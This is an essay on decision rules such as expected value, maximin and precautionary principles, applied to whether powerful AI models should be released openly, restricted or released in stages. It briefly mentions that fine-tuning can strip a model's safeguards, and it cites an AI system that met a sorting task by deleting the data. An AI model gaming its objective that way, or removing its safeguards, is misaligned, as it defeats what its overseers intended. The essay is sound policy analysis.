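# Decision rules beyond expected value for choosing between AI misuse and AI power concentration

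## The choice between two risks, and why expected value may not settle it

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing between options when the outcomes are uncertain. The best known is expected value, which scores each possible outcome, weights the scores by their probabilities, and picks the option with the highest total. Making the most powerful AI widely available may help people cause mass harm, while keeping it in a few hands may give those few lasting power over everyone else. Neither side of the argument over access has probabilities that the other accepts, so some writers have turned to rules that need few probabilities or none, such as judging each option by its worst outcome.

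Misuse risk is the danger that many people gain AI capabilities and some use them for large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber attacks. Power-concentration risk is the danger that a few firms, officials or states control the strongest AI and use it to dominate everyone else. Much of the argument is about open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and modify.

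A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off abusers. It loses these controls if it publishes the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes how people can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples they choose) without the developer finding out. The developer can't take the model back either; *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says there is "no undo button". How much harm follows is less clear. Fine-tuning the largest models takes money and expertise, so the risk from them comes mostly from well-resourced attackers, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that nobody knows how much danger open weights add to what closed models already pose.

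Restriction has its own risks. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on AI as a "normal technology", that licences and bans on open weights would reduce competition, concentrate the market, and leave only a few companies' researchers with the deep access that safety work needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that some models might enable acute misuse if their developers opened them, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept them closed. Whittlestone and Ovadya contrasted malicious use with concentration of power in a 2019 paper, which *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) includes in its review. The review finds that the main disagreement about openness between researchers on AI safety and on AI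 ethics is how much central control over AI is justified.

Not everyone agrees that there is a trade-off. Narayanan and Kapoor think wide access often protects people against misuse as well, because defenders also get the tools. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restriction on its own may reduce governments' visibility without a comparable reduction in risk. Someone who agrees with them will find the choice easier than this section suggests.

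Three options represent the many possible policies. Open release means publishing the weights of the strongest models. Restricted access means leaving those models with a few licensed, monitored developers. Staged release means opening models after testing and a delay, during which governments and companies build defences. Real arrangements vary more, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) describes a spectrum from models a company uses only internally, through paid online access, to full publication of weights, data and code.

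### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

A car insurer knows what can happen to a driver and has years of records on how often it does. Economists call this a situation of risk: known outcomes with known probabilities. In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight set it apart from situations where people can list the outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them, which now go by the name of Knightian uncertainty. (The "risk" in "misuse risk" is the everyday word, not Knight's.)

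Deep uncertainty is broader. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and the dispute over access to AI has all three. People disagree about how the system works. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that automated discovery of software flaws tends to favour defenders, and if they are wrong, the case for open release in cybersecurity is weaker. People also disagree about the probabilities, as the rest of this section describes, and about how bad lasting domination would be compared with mass death.

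In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think the problem is worse than the one Knight described. A regulator who worries that a new drug may damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, but not how often it will happen. With the most advanced AI, they argue, nobody has thought of many of the possible disasters, so there is no complete list of events to assign probabilities to. Using any table with a fixed number of columns, including the one below, means assuming that the list is complete.

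### The shared table

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a grid, with the options as rows and the states as columns. States are ways the world might be, which the philosopher Johanna Thoma describes as conditions outside one's control that still matter for what one should do. The scores in this grid run from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). They illustrate how the rules work and are not estimates.

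| Option | Misuse: attackers would outpace defenders | Concentration: whoever controls restricted AI would abuse it | Calm: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Restricted access | 70 | 5 | 80 |
| Staged release | 45 | 35 | 85 |

Open release does best in the calm state, where everyone gets the benefits and nobody does much damage with them. In the misuse state it scores only 10, while restricted access scores 70 because it holds most attackers back. Restricted access scores just 5 if the people in charge would abuse their position. Open release scores only 50 in that case, on the assumption that a firm or government bent on domination could do some harm even if rivals held similar models. Staged release scores between the other two in every column. Both dangers could be real at once, but the table omits that possibility to keep the arithmetic short.

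The column headings say "would" because the states should not depend on which policy is chosen. Suppose the columns were instead "a mass attack happens" and "no mass attack happens". If an attack happens, people are badly off under any policy, but open release has at least spread some benefits beforehand. If no attack happens, open release is better again. It therefore looks best in both columns, but this comparison ignores whether open release makes an attack more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a person who enjoys smoking and is deciding whether to quit. If the columns are lengths of life, smoking looks better in every column, but only because the table ignores the effect of smoking on length of life. The columns should instead describe something smoking doesn't change, such as how the smoker's body would react to tobacco.

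The shared table does the same with attackers and controllers. Its misuse state is a fact about what attackers could do if developers published the strongest weights now, and that fact holds whether or not anyone publishes them. Staged release fits this a little awkwardly, because its purpose is to use the delay to strengthen defences. The table records that effect in the score (45, where open release gets 10) and leaves the column unchanged. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of expected value lets the probabilities differ from option to option, so it can handle columns that depend on which option is chosen. A rule that uses no probabilities can record an option's effect on the likelihood of a disaster only in the scores.

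The scores also need a common scale. Expected value adds points from different columns, so a point has to mean the same thing in each. The scale's starting point and unit size do not matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, where switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which day was hotter. But it would matter a lot if someone scored the misuse column in lives and the concentration column in political freedom, each from 0 to 100, and then added them.

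Some philosophers doubt that a common scale always exists. Suppose a person is torn between a career in the army and one in the priesthood, and prefers neither. If the two were exactly equal in value, a slightly higher army salary should settle the matter, but it doesn't. The table gives 10 to open release when attackers have the upper hand and 5 to restricted access when its controllers turn abusive, so it treats the abuse as slightly worse. A reader who cannot compare mass death with lasting domination in this way can object to the table before considering any probabilities.

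### Expected value, worked twice

The expected value of an option is the sum, over all states, of the probability of the state times the option's score in it. Take someone who thinks both dangers unlikely, with a probability of 0.1 for misuse, 0.1 for concentration and 0.8 for calm:

- Open release: 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.8 × 100 = 86
- Restricted access: 0.1 × 70 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.8 × 80 = 71.5
- Staged release: 0.1 × 45 + 0.1 × 35 + 0.8 × 85 = 76

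Open release wins comfortably. Now take someone who agrees about concentration but thinks it as likely as not that attackers would outpace defenders, so that the probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4:

- Open release: 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 50
- Restricted access: 0.5 × 70 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.4 × 80 = 67.5
- Staged release: 0.5 × 45 + 0.1 × 35 + 0.4 × 85 = 60

Restricted access now wins by about as much as it lost before. These two people agree on every score in the table and disagree only about one probability.

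The point where the verdict flips is easy to find. Write *m* for the probability of the misuse state and *c* for the probability of the concentration state, which leaves 1 − *m* − *c* for calm. Moving from open release to restricted access gains 60 points in the misuse state, loses 45 in the concentration state and loses 20 in the calm one. The two options tie when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

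60*m* = 45*c* + 20(1 − *m* − *c*)

80*m* = 20 + 25*c*

*m* = 0.25 + 0.3125*c*

Restricted access is better than open release if the misuse probability is above this threshold, and open release is better if it is below. With *c* at 0.1, as in both examples, the threshold is about 0.28. Increasing the concentration probability *c* from 0 to 0.4 raises the threshold only from 0.25 to 0.375, partly because the added probability comes out of the calm state, where open release was already better.

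Staged release came second both times, but it scores highest when both dangers are fairly likely. It beats open release when *m* is above 0.3, and it beats restricted access when *m* is below about 0.17 + 0.83*c*. Both conditions can hold only if *c* is above 0.16. With *m* and *c* both at 0.4, the totals are 49 for staged release, 46 for restricted access and 44 for open release.

The threshold depends on the scores as much as on the table's layout. Someone who thinks society would cope tolerably with attackers might give open release 50 in the misuse state instead of 10. The threshold then doubles, to 0.5 + 0.625*c*, and open release scores higher in the second example, 70 to 67.5. So two people can agree on every probability and still choose differently because they disagree about how bad a disaster would be.

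### Whether AI risk probabilities have a basis

Expected value gives a definite answer for any pair of probabilities, but we need some way to estimate them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no reliable way to do this for the most serious AI risks. They explicitly reject cost-benefit analysis that maximises expected utility, where "utility" means the score given to an outcome. They focus on the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which is different from both dangers in the table, but their example of a burdensome policy that such estimates would have to justify is restricting open releases.

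Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to convince a sceptic. One is induction from a reference class, a set of similar past events, as when an insurer looks up drivers in the same city. Human extinction by AI has no such class. People have tried the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor find that neither is evidence about whether someone will build a superintelligent system and lose control of it. Another way is deduction from a model that everyone trusts. This works tolerably well for asteroid impacts, because astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to large ones with a few assumptions from physics. AI risk depends on technical progress and governance, for which no comparable model exists. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

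They support this with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which AI experts and forecasters with strong track records spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the forecasters. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. An expert near the top of that range gave a probability at least 100 times that of a forecaster near the bottom of the forecasters' range.

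Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show which forecasters to trust about rare events. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probabilities, but one never gives a forecast below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Showing that this forecaster is worse would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and around a trillion under another. In practice, then, nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating small probabilities from scores alone. The opposite habit can be detected, because the first rule gives an infinite penalty if an event that a forecaster called impossible happens even once.

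The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replied that experts do reason from past events, one component at a time. For the chance that someone builds AI more capable than people in general, they can look at the narrow fields where machines already surpass us. For the chance that such a system would pursue the wrong goals, there are existing systems that went wrong, like one whose task was to sort data quickly and which deleted the data. For what might follow, there is the record of species that humans or invasive animals have wiped out. Multiply the components and the result is an estimate. Tokson accepts that it will be rough, and adds that governments have acted on rough estimates about pandemics and climate change. (Tokson also favours judging policies by their worst outcome, which is a separate argument.)

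This answers the claim that history offers nothing at all, but it is less help to anyone who needs a number. If each of three components could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, their product could be anywhere from about 0.008 to 0.51, a 64-fold range, so breaking the question into parts has not narrowed the estimate. A precedent can show that something is possible and perhaps not rare, but it does not settle whether it happens 30% or 3% of the time. That difference determines whether the estimate is past the tie line on the shared table or nowhere near it.

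Others want to improve the numbers. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus defends them partly because they hold forecasters to account, since anyone can check who was right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about milestones of that kind but object to putting numbers on rare and final events. Carpenter and colleagues propose a repeated process in which teams write detailed disaster scenarios and insurance underwriters estimate the probability and losses of each. Their model is an American terrorism insurance scheme in which insurers estimate losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. This approach seems promising for misuse, but it is harder to see how an underwriter would estimate the probability and losses of a government slowly becoming impossible to remove.

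Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also has a weakness, which a reader pointed out in the comments beneath their essay. They argue that the risk can't be estimated, but then say that restricting AI development is likely to increase it. The same uncertainty should apply to that claim. Their better argument, about legitimacy, is that a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they cannot reasonably reject, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction. This is a serious argument, but it rests on a political principle that would apply even if we had reliable probabilities.

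Another reader points out that a forecast of AI catastrophe already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it, so it mixes the state of the world with the policy. Even a perfect forecast of that kind would not supply *m* for the shared table. Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor Tokson gives a figure for *c*, the chance that those in control of restricted AI would abuse it. The tie line depends on both *m* and *c*, but their dispute isn't about either number.

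### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians defend probabilities differently, without looking for a basis for them. They treat a probability as a degree of belief, and many hold that anyone who chooses has one, whether or not they admit it. The classic support is a theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage. If a person's preferences over a large set of possible acts satisfy Savage's conditions (being able to rank any two acts is one of them), then exactly one assignment of probabilities to states makes that person a maximiser of expected utility. For example, someone who accepts the scores in the shared table, puts the probability of concentration at 0.1 and still prefers open release to restricted access is acting as if the probability of misuse were below 0.28. Refusing to state a probability doesn't change that, and it prevents others from criticising the one being acted on.

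The blogger Scott Alexander, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, makes a more everyday case for using probabilities. People already say that things are "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and a percentage is a clearer way to say this. Giving one doesn't imply expertise. A fair coin has a 50% chance of heads, and so does a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction. Alexander grants that opinions about AI are lightly held, but still thinks a probability is the best way to express them. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with this in principle, but they object to basing public policy on these particular numbers.

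The Bayesian reply is right that choices have implications, so the exercise with the tie line is worth doing. But the preference for open release shows only that the chooser acts as if *m* were between 0 and 0.28. To pin down one number, Savage's theorem needs preferences over every conceivable pairing of states with outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these include acts nobody could perform, such as one that guarantees a walker a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires such a complete set of preferences. Someone who is still trying to choose also can't use a probability that has to be inferred from their choice.

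There is also evidence that sensible people do not choose as if they had exact probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which implies they think fewer than 30 balls are black. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which implies they think more than 30 are black, so no single probability fits both choices. A strict Bayesian will say this is a mistake, and perhaps it is.

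The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin give an example about tennis that is harder to dismiss. A woman knows two players well and knows they are evenly matched. She knows nothing about the players in another match. By Alexander's reasoning, each player in both matches has a 50% chance of winning, yet it seems reasonable for her to bet on the first match and not the second. If so, a decision can depend on how much evidence supports a probability, which the probability alone doesn't show.

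One response is to let a belief be a range instead of a single number. Suppose the evidence shows only that the probability of misuse is between 0.1 and 0.5, the values in the two examples above, and the probability of concentration is 0.1. Open release is best if the probability of misuse is below about 0.28, and restricted access is best if it is higher. A Bayesian who insists on a single number from the range is in effect asking the chooser to pick the policy first, because the evidence doesn't determine which side of 0.28 the number should be on.

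## Maximin: judging each option by its worst outcome

Maximin needs no number from the range, because it uses no probabilities at all. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule between 1939 and 1950. A person who follows it finds the worst score in each option's row and picks the option whose worst score is highest. If *u*(*a*, *s*) is the score of option *a* in state *s*, the rule is to choose the *a* with the largest value of

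min over all *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*)

Wald took maximin from game theory. The chooser acts as if an opponent will see the choice and then pick the state that gives the chooser the worst outcome.

Here is the rule at work on the two options that people argue about most:

- Open release scores 10, 50 and 100, so its worst score is 10, in the misuse state.
- Restricted access scores 70, 5 and 80, so its worst score is 5, in the concentration state.

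Open release wins, 10 to 5. Suppose someone thinks abuse by the controllers would be slightly less terrible and raises restricted access's score in the concentration state from 5 to 15. Restricted access then wins, 15 to 10. The same change barely changes expected value. For the person who gave each danger a probability of 0.1, it adds one point to restricted access, which still loses, 86 to 72.5.

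The other scores in these two rows hardly matter. If open release scored 11 instead of 100 in the calm state, maximin would still choose it over restricted access. The choice depends on whether a world in which attackers have the upper hand is better or worse than one in which an abusive few control the strongest AI. Unlike expected value, maximin needs only a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best, not scores on a common scale. But the ranking has to include those two disasters, so someone who cannot compare mass death with lasting domination cannot use maximin here either.

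Staged release has a worst score of 35, far above the worst scores of the other two options, so maximin ranks it first. That score depends on the assumptions that a delay would strengthen defences and that the people holding the models would open them afterwards. Anyone who doubts either assumption would have to choose between the other two options.

Maximin can be extremely cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If the better scenario had a probability of 0.99, the expected values would be about 7 and 14.9, and following maximin would be absurd. Its defenders therefore recommend it only in particular circumstances.

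### Arguments from the worst case

Tokson explicitly uses maximin to argue for regulating AI. When a new technology carries a real risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify, Tokson writes, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome, and AI is a prime example of such a technology. Tokson had a fairly mild policy in mind, California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill to impose basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. Tokson called the bill "a small step in the right direction".

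Tokson argues that governments should regulate because regulation would reduce a catastrophic risk, but maximin supports that conclusion only if the worst outcome under regulation is also less bad than the worst outcome without it. This is easy to believe about basic safety requirements, but much harder to believe about leaving the strongest models to a few licensed developers. Tokson also accepts that regulation would be a mistake if the innovation it prevented were worth more than the harm it avoided. That is sensible, but strict maximin doesn't weigh benefits against harms.

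Advocates of open access make the same kind of argument without naming the rule. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) opposed a proposal to license the most advanced models. He argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, just as nobody can make a pen incapable of harm, so the only way to prevent misuse is to let the public reach the model only through a narrow service. Howard argued that the few people with full access would then become far more powerful than everyone else, and that anyone who wants power would try to steal the weights, train a rival model or get a job where the weights are.

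Howard then divides the future into two cases. If AI never becomes overwhelmingly powerful, licensing is at worst an unnecessary rule that favours incumbents. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing could lead to "the destruction of society", and people might never be able to reverse it. Howard says we should concentrate on this second possibility.

Howard's argument implies that openness is better than licensing whether or not AI is overwhelmingly powerful. If he is right, nobody needs a special rule for worst cases. The doubtful part is how well openness would do if AI is overwhelmingly powerful. Howard argues that most people are not malicious, and that experts in security and biology could protect everyone better if they had full access. But if a few malicious people could still do enough damage, both openness and licensing have a catastrophe as their worst outcome,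 and the reader still has to decide which is worse.

When Howard wrote, the best open models were weaker than GPT-4. By July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 was approaching the performance of the leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and the Trump administration was considering action against open models. Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies responded by signing Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

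Most of the letter concerns ordinary benefits. The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models cheaply, increase competition, and protect customers from dependence on one supplier. Many of the signatories sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on. They admit that open weights carry real risks, but warn that a few closed models would be "single points of failure", which attackers could breach and which could fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Such failures would be serious, but much less bad than lasting tyranny. The signatories mostly argue that openness does more good than harm, which is closer to expected value than to maximin.

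Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, came closer to maximin two weeks later in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He asks the reader to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had such a lawyer, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Zuckerberg thinks the same holds for cybersecurity, business and politics, and concludes that safety comes from a balance of power. In his view, the "most dangerous scenario" is one where leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because nothing could then check the result. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said centralisation was more worrying than any of the specific risks others talk about.

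Zuckerberg does rank one worst case below the others and choose the policy that avoids it. But he also denies that wide access has a comparable worst case, because he expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers. On biology, he instead says that few precedents show how likely an attack is, that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, and that policy should adjust if harmful examples emerge. He therefore judges concentration by its worst case and biological weapons by their track record, whereas maximin requires treating both dangers the same way.

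David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, doubts that the balance would hold. Cold War strategists struggled to keep nuclear deterrence stable with two main players, and universal access to superintelligence would create 8.3 billion. Wroe also rejects the choice as Zuckerberg presents it, because the alternative to unrestricted access could be regulation by elected governments rather than rule by one or two laboratories. This is an argument against the 5 in the shared table, since the worst outcome of restriction might not be so bad with proper checks on the controllers. The safety advocate Anthony Aguirre, whose response to Zuckerberg was reported in Fortune (2026), wants a pause on advanced AI development, which would add a fourth row to the table.

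Alex Gladstein, who helps activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, argues from tyrannies that already exist. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026), Gladstein describes a dissident planning a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the government may obtain her questions from the company, or a spy may steal them. If she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, her questions never leave it. Gladstein concludes that losing open weights would be "a catastrophe for human rights, journalism, and democracy".

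This is good evidence that open models help people under abusive governments, and it supports the large gap between 50 and 5 in the concentration column. It is weaker evidence for releasing the strongest models. Gladstein says that models small enough for a phone cannot run the AI assistants that activists need, so capability matters. But organising a protest does not require the abilities that would help someone build a biological weapon.

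### Amodei's two nightmares

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign the July letter and answered it with a post that describes "nightmare scenarios" of both kinds. He worries most that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build stronger AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or impose extremely deep repression. His secondary concern is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems, pursuing goals their developers did not intend. He accepts that open weights may increase this secondary danger.

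Amodei agrees with much of the letter but not with its claim that broad access helps defenders. In biology, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even if everything went well. He still opposes a ban on open weights and proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

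Like the open-access writers, Amodei puts tyranny first, but he does not conclude that developers should publish their strongest models. He thinks publication makes no difference to the main danger, because the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and hands to its army and secret police.

On this view, open release and restricted access get the same score in the concentration state of the shared table. If that score is 5, it is the worst outcome for both options, and maximin ranks them equally. A common extension of the rule breaks ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes. These are 10 for open release and 70 for restricted access, so the extended rule favours restricted access. Someone can therefore consider tyranny the worst possible outcome and still use worst-case reasoning to favour restriction.

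However, Amodei's nightmare does not quite match the table's column, which covers abuse by whoever controls restricted AI and would include American companies and officials. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a related criticism. It argues that Anthropic sells its best models to the American government and defence sector, so the company seems to object to state control of powerful AI only when the wrong state has it.

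### Whether lasting tyranny is worse than extinction

The worst outcome of AI misuse is human extinction, and the worst outcome of AI power concentration is a tyranny that never ends. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan suggested that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction". One way to defend this is to suppose that life under the regime is so bad that its subjects would be better off never having been born. Each new generation would then add to the harm, while extinction would add nothing further. If most lives under the regime would still be worth living, extinction is probably worse.

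Unlike extinction, a tyranny may end. Totalitarian governments have collapsed or softened before, and the survivors have rebuilt. Caplan argues that these governments fell or softened partly because new leaders lost their predecessors' commitment and partly because freer countries existed outside. A world government with good enough surveillance might face neither threat.

The yearly chance that such a regime would collapse matters a lot. With a 1% chance, it would last about 100 years on average, and with a 0.01% chance, about 10,000. But maximin was supposed to make probabilities unnecessary. A strict follower of the rule would have to split the concentration state in two, one in which the tyranny ends and one in which it never does, and judge restricted access by the second, even though tyrannies usually end.

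Misuse must also be judged by its worst outcome. Most attacks, even terrible ones, would leave survivors who could recover, but under strict maximin only an attack that leaves none counts. It is easy to use the worst case for one risk and forget to do so for the other, and people who make this mistake may still believe they are applying maximin. Someone who compares a survivable attack with permanent domination will favour open release, while someone who compares extinction with a few decades of bad government will favour restricted access.

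### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin in the course of a theory of justice, but only as a rule of thumb for unusual situations. Rawls listed three features that such a situation should have:

- Nobody can attach reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The person choosing cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
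- The options that maximin rejects could lead to outcomes that the person can hardly accept.

The case for the rule is strongest when all three hold to a high degree. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned them into what Gardiner called the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, with the further requirement that the outcomes be realistic. (Other precautionary principles work differently, for example by deciding who has to prove that something is safe.)

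Gardiner illustrates the rule with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, it seems foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50. Gardiner thinks that buying insurance follows the same logic, and that climate change also meets the conditions, because the cost of stabilising emissions is large but manageable. But *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a collection of practices from navigation fits our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single principle does.

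The lack of reliable probabilities is the easiest condition to meet, since neither danger has a probability that both sides accept. The condition about gains is harder to meet. In the calm state, restricted access scores 80 and open release scores 100. Someone worried about misuse might be fairly happy to give up those 20 points, particularly if the restriction covered only a handful of models and people could still use them through a paid service. The signatories of the July letter would not, and neither would Gladstein's dissident, who needs a model that no company can monitor.

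Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* criticizes the condition even in the setting Rawls designed it for. Rawls describes a person's life plan as made up of smaller plans that can succeed separately, so it is odd to treat the whole plan as either succeeding or failing. The same could be said of a society, since cheaper software and faster medical research are worth having even if its politics goes badly.

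A bigger problem is that the choice over access involves giving up more than ordinary gains. On the original scores, maximin picks open release because its worst score is 10 rather than restricted access's 5. Someone who follows the rule gives up restricted access's 70 in the misuse state, and to satisfy Rawls's condition would have to care very little about the difference between 10 and 70, which is the difference between mass harm and a threat that defenders mostly contain. If the 5 becomes 15, maximin picks restricted access, and they would have to be nearly indifferent between 15 and 50 in the concentration state. In Gardiner's gamble, caution costs at most a $50 bonus (strictly, $100 if the cautious gamble also turns out badly), whereas here caution about one disaster leaves people less protected against the other.

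The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition differently, as meaning that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. This reading supports maximin when the cautious option rules out such outcomes. But if mass death and lasting domination are both that bad, neither open release nor restricted access rules such outcomes out.

The remaining condition is that the rejected option could have an unacceptable outcome, which is true whichever option maximin rejects. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this condition also implies that the guaranteed minimum must be acceptable, and neither 10 nor 5 looks acceptable. Gardiner's gamble, for example, would be much less persuasive if life imprisonment replaced the slap on the wrist.

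Staged release fits the conditions better. It guarantees at least 35. In the misuse state it scores 25 points below the best option for that state, and in each of the others the gap is 15. Whether 35 is an acceptable minimum depends on what happens in the world given that score, which the score doesn't describe.

### Sunstein's objections

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses four objections to using maximin in regulation. The weakest, in Sunstein's view, is that the rule is trivial, since you should obviously spend a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe. Sunstein responds that real disputes are rarely like this. Eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so the interesting question is whether to follow maximin when doing so means giving up large gains. Following it in those cases requires dropping or weakening Rawls's condition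 about gains, and with it a good part of Rawls's argument.

Economists have also objected that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. In one example, the first option has a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful outcome and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible one. The second has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin requires choosing the second, which seems crazy. Sunstein replies that the example includes probabilities, while maximin is meant for situations without them.

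The objection regains some force, though, if people know a range for the probability of disaster. Even if that probability is certainly between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin would have us give up almost anything to avoid the disaster. Some versions of the rule use the worst probability in the range instead of the worst state, so they at least take the range into account.

Another objection, which Milton Friedman took from Savage, is that there is no such thing as uncertainty without probabilities. Sunstein answers that a probability inferred from someone's choice may have no basis. An observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. This seems right, but Bayesians never claimed that such probabilities had a basis.

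Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that true uncertainty is rare, because regulators nearly always know something, such as that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 5%. He largely concedes this, but thinks we face some of the rare cases now. For example, he doubts that anyone has grounds for choosing between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within 50years. But someone who is sure that the probability lies between 10% and 60% still has information that maximin doesn't use.

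Sunstein would decide whether to use maximin by asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option could yield 10 or −5 and another 15 or −6. Maximin picks the first. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but silly if it is trivial and 15 is far better than 10. A regulator can often tell which case applies without knowing any probabilities, but needs to know roughly how far apart the outcomes are, not just how they rank.

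Open release and restricted access do badly on this test. Their worst outcomes are only 5 points apart, while choosing open release gives up 60 points in the misuse state. Staged release does better, because its worst outcome is 25 points above open release's and it gives up 15 points each in the calm and concentration states. Sunstein would consider maximin with numbers like these, provided that staging works as the table assumes.

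In *Maximin*, Sunstein concludes that the rule is generally a bad idea for regulation because it would probably make people worse off. He lists some circumstances that make it more attractive. In two of them, the worst case is either terrible and fairly likely, or unlikely but so terrible that preventing it is worthwhile on average. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already recommends prevention in both, so maximin adds little. In the others, nobody can assign probabilities, or extreme outcomes are more common than usual. The difficulty there is again that prevention may cost a great deal.

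Sunstein also notes that technology may have "miracles" as well as disasters, extraordinarily good results of low or unknown probability. AI that cured most diseases would be one. Maximin ignores miracles but lets even an unlikely disaster determine the decision. A defender of maximin needs to justify this difference, and can't do so by saying that the probabilities of disasters are unknown, because the probabilities of miracles are unknown too.

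### Extinction under every option

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more basic objection in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). We can never completely eliminate the risk of extinction, since a change in the state of empty space that began in a remote galaxy could already be on its way to destroy us. Extinction is therefore the worst case whatever we do, so under maximin we should choose whatever is best on the assumption that it is about to happen. Bostrom rejects the rule because it implies that we should all start partying. He prefers to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, which requires probabilities.

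Adding a column to the shared table for a world in which everyone dies soon regardless of policy shows how this would go wrong. Open release might score 3 there, staged release 2 and restricted access 1, because open release spreads the most benefits before the end. These would be the lowest scores in each row, so maximin would pick open release, and the misuse and concentration columns that the table was meant to compare would have no influence. If all three options scored 0 in the new column, the tie-breaking version would restore the original verdict by comparing the next-lowest scores, 35, 10 and 5, but it can't help when the scores in the new column differ even slightly.

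Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic gives a partial answer. Hopster lists similar proposals by other writers, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement" and Carter and Peterson's "de minimis requirement", named after the legal principle that the law ignores trifles. Any of these would let us delete a column about collapsing space. But nuclear war might also kill everyone under any policy on AI access, and it is much harder to dismiss as unrealistic. A defender of maximin could reply that the table should leave out disasters that the choice does not affect. That seems to me a reasonable way to set up the problem, but it is an addition to the rule.

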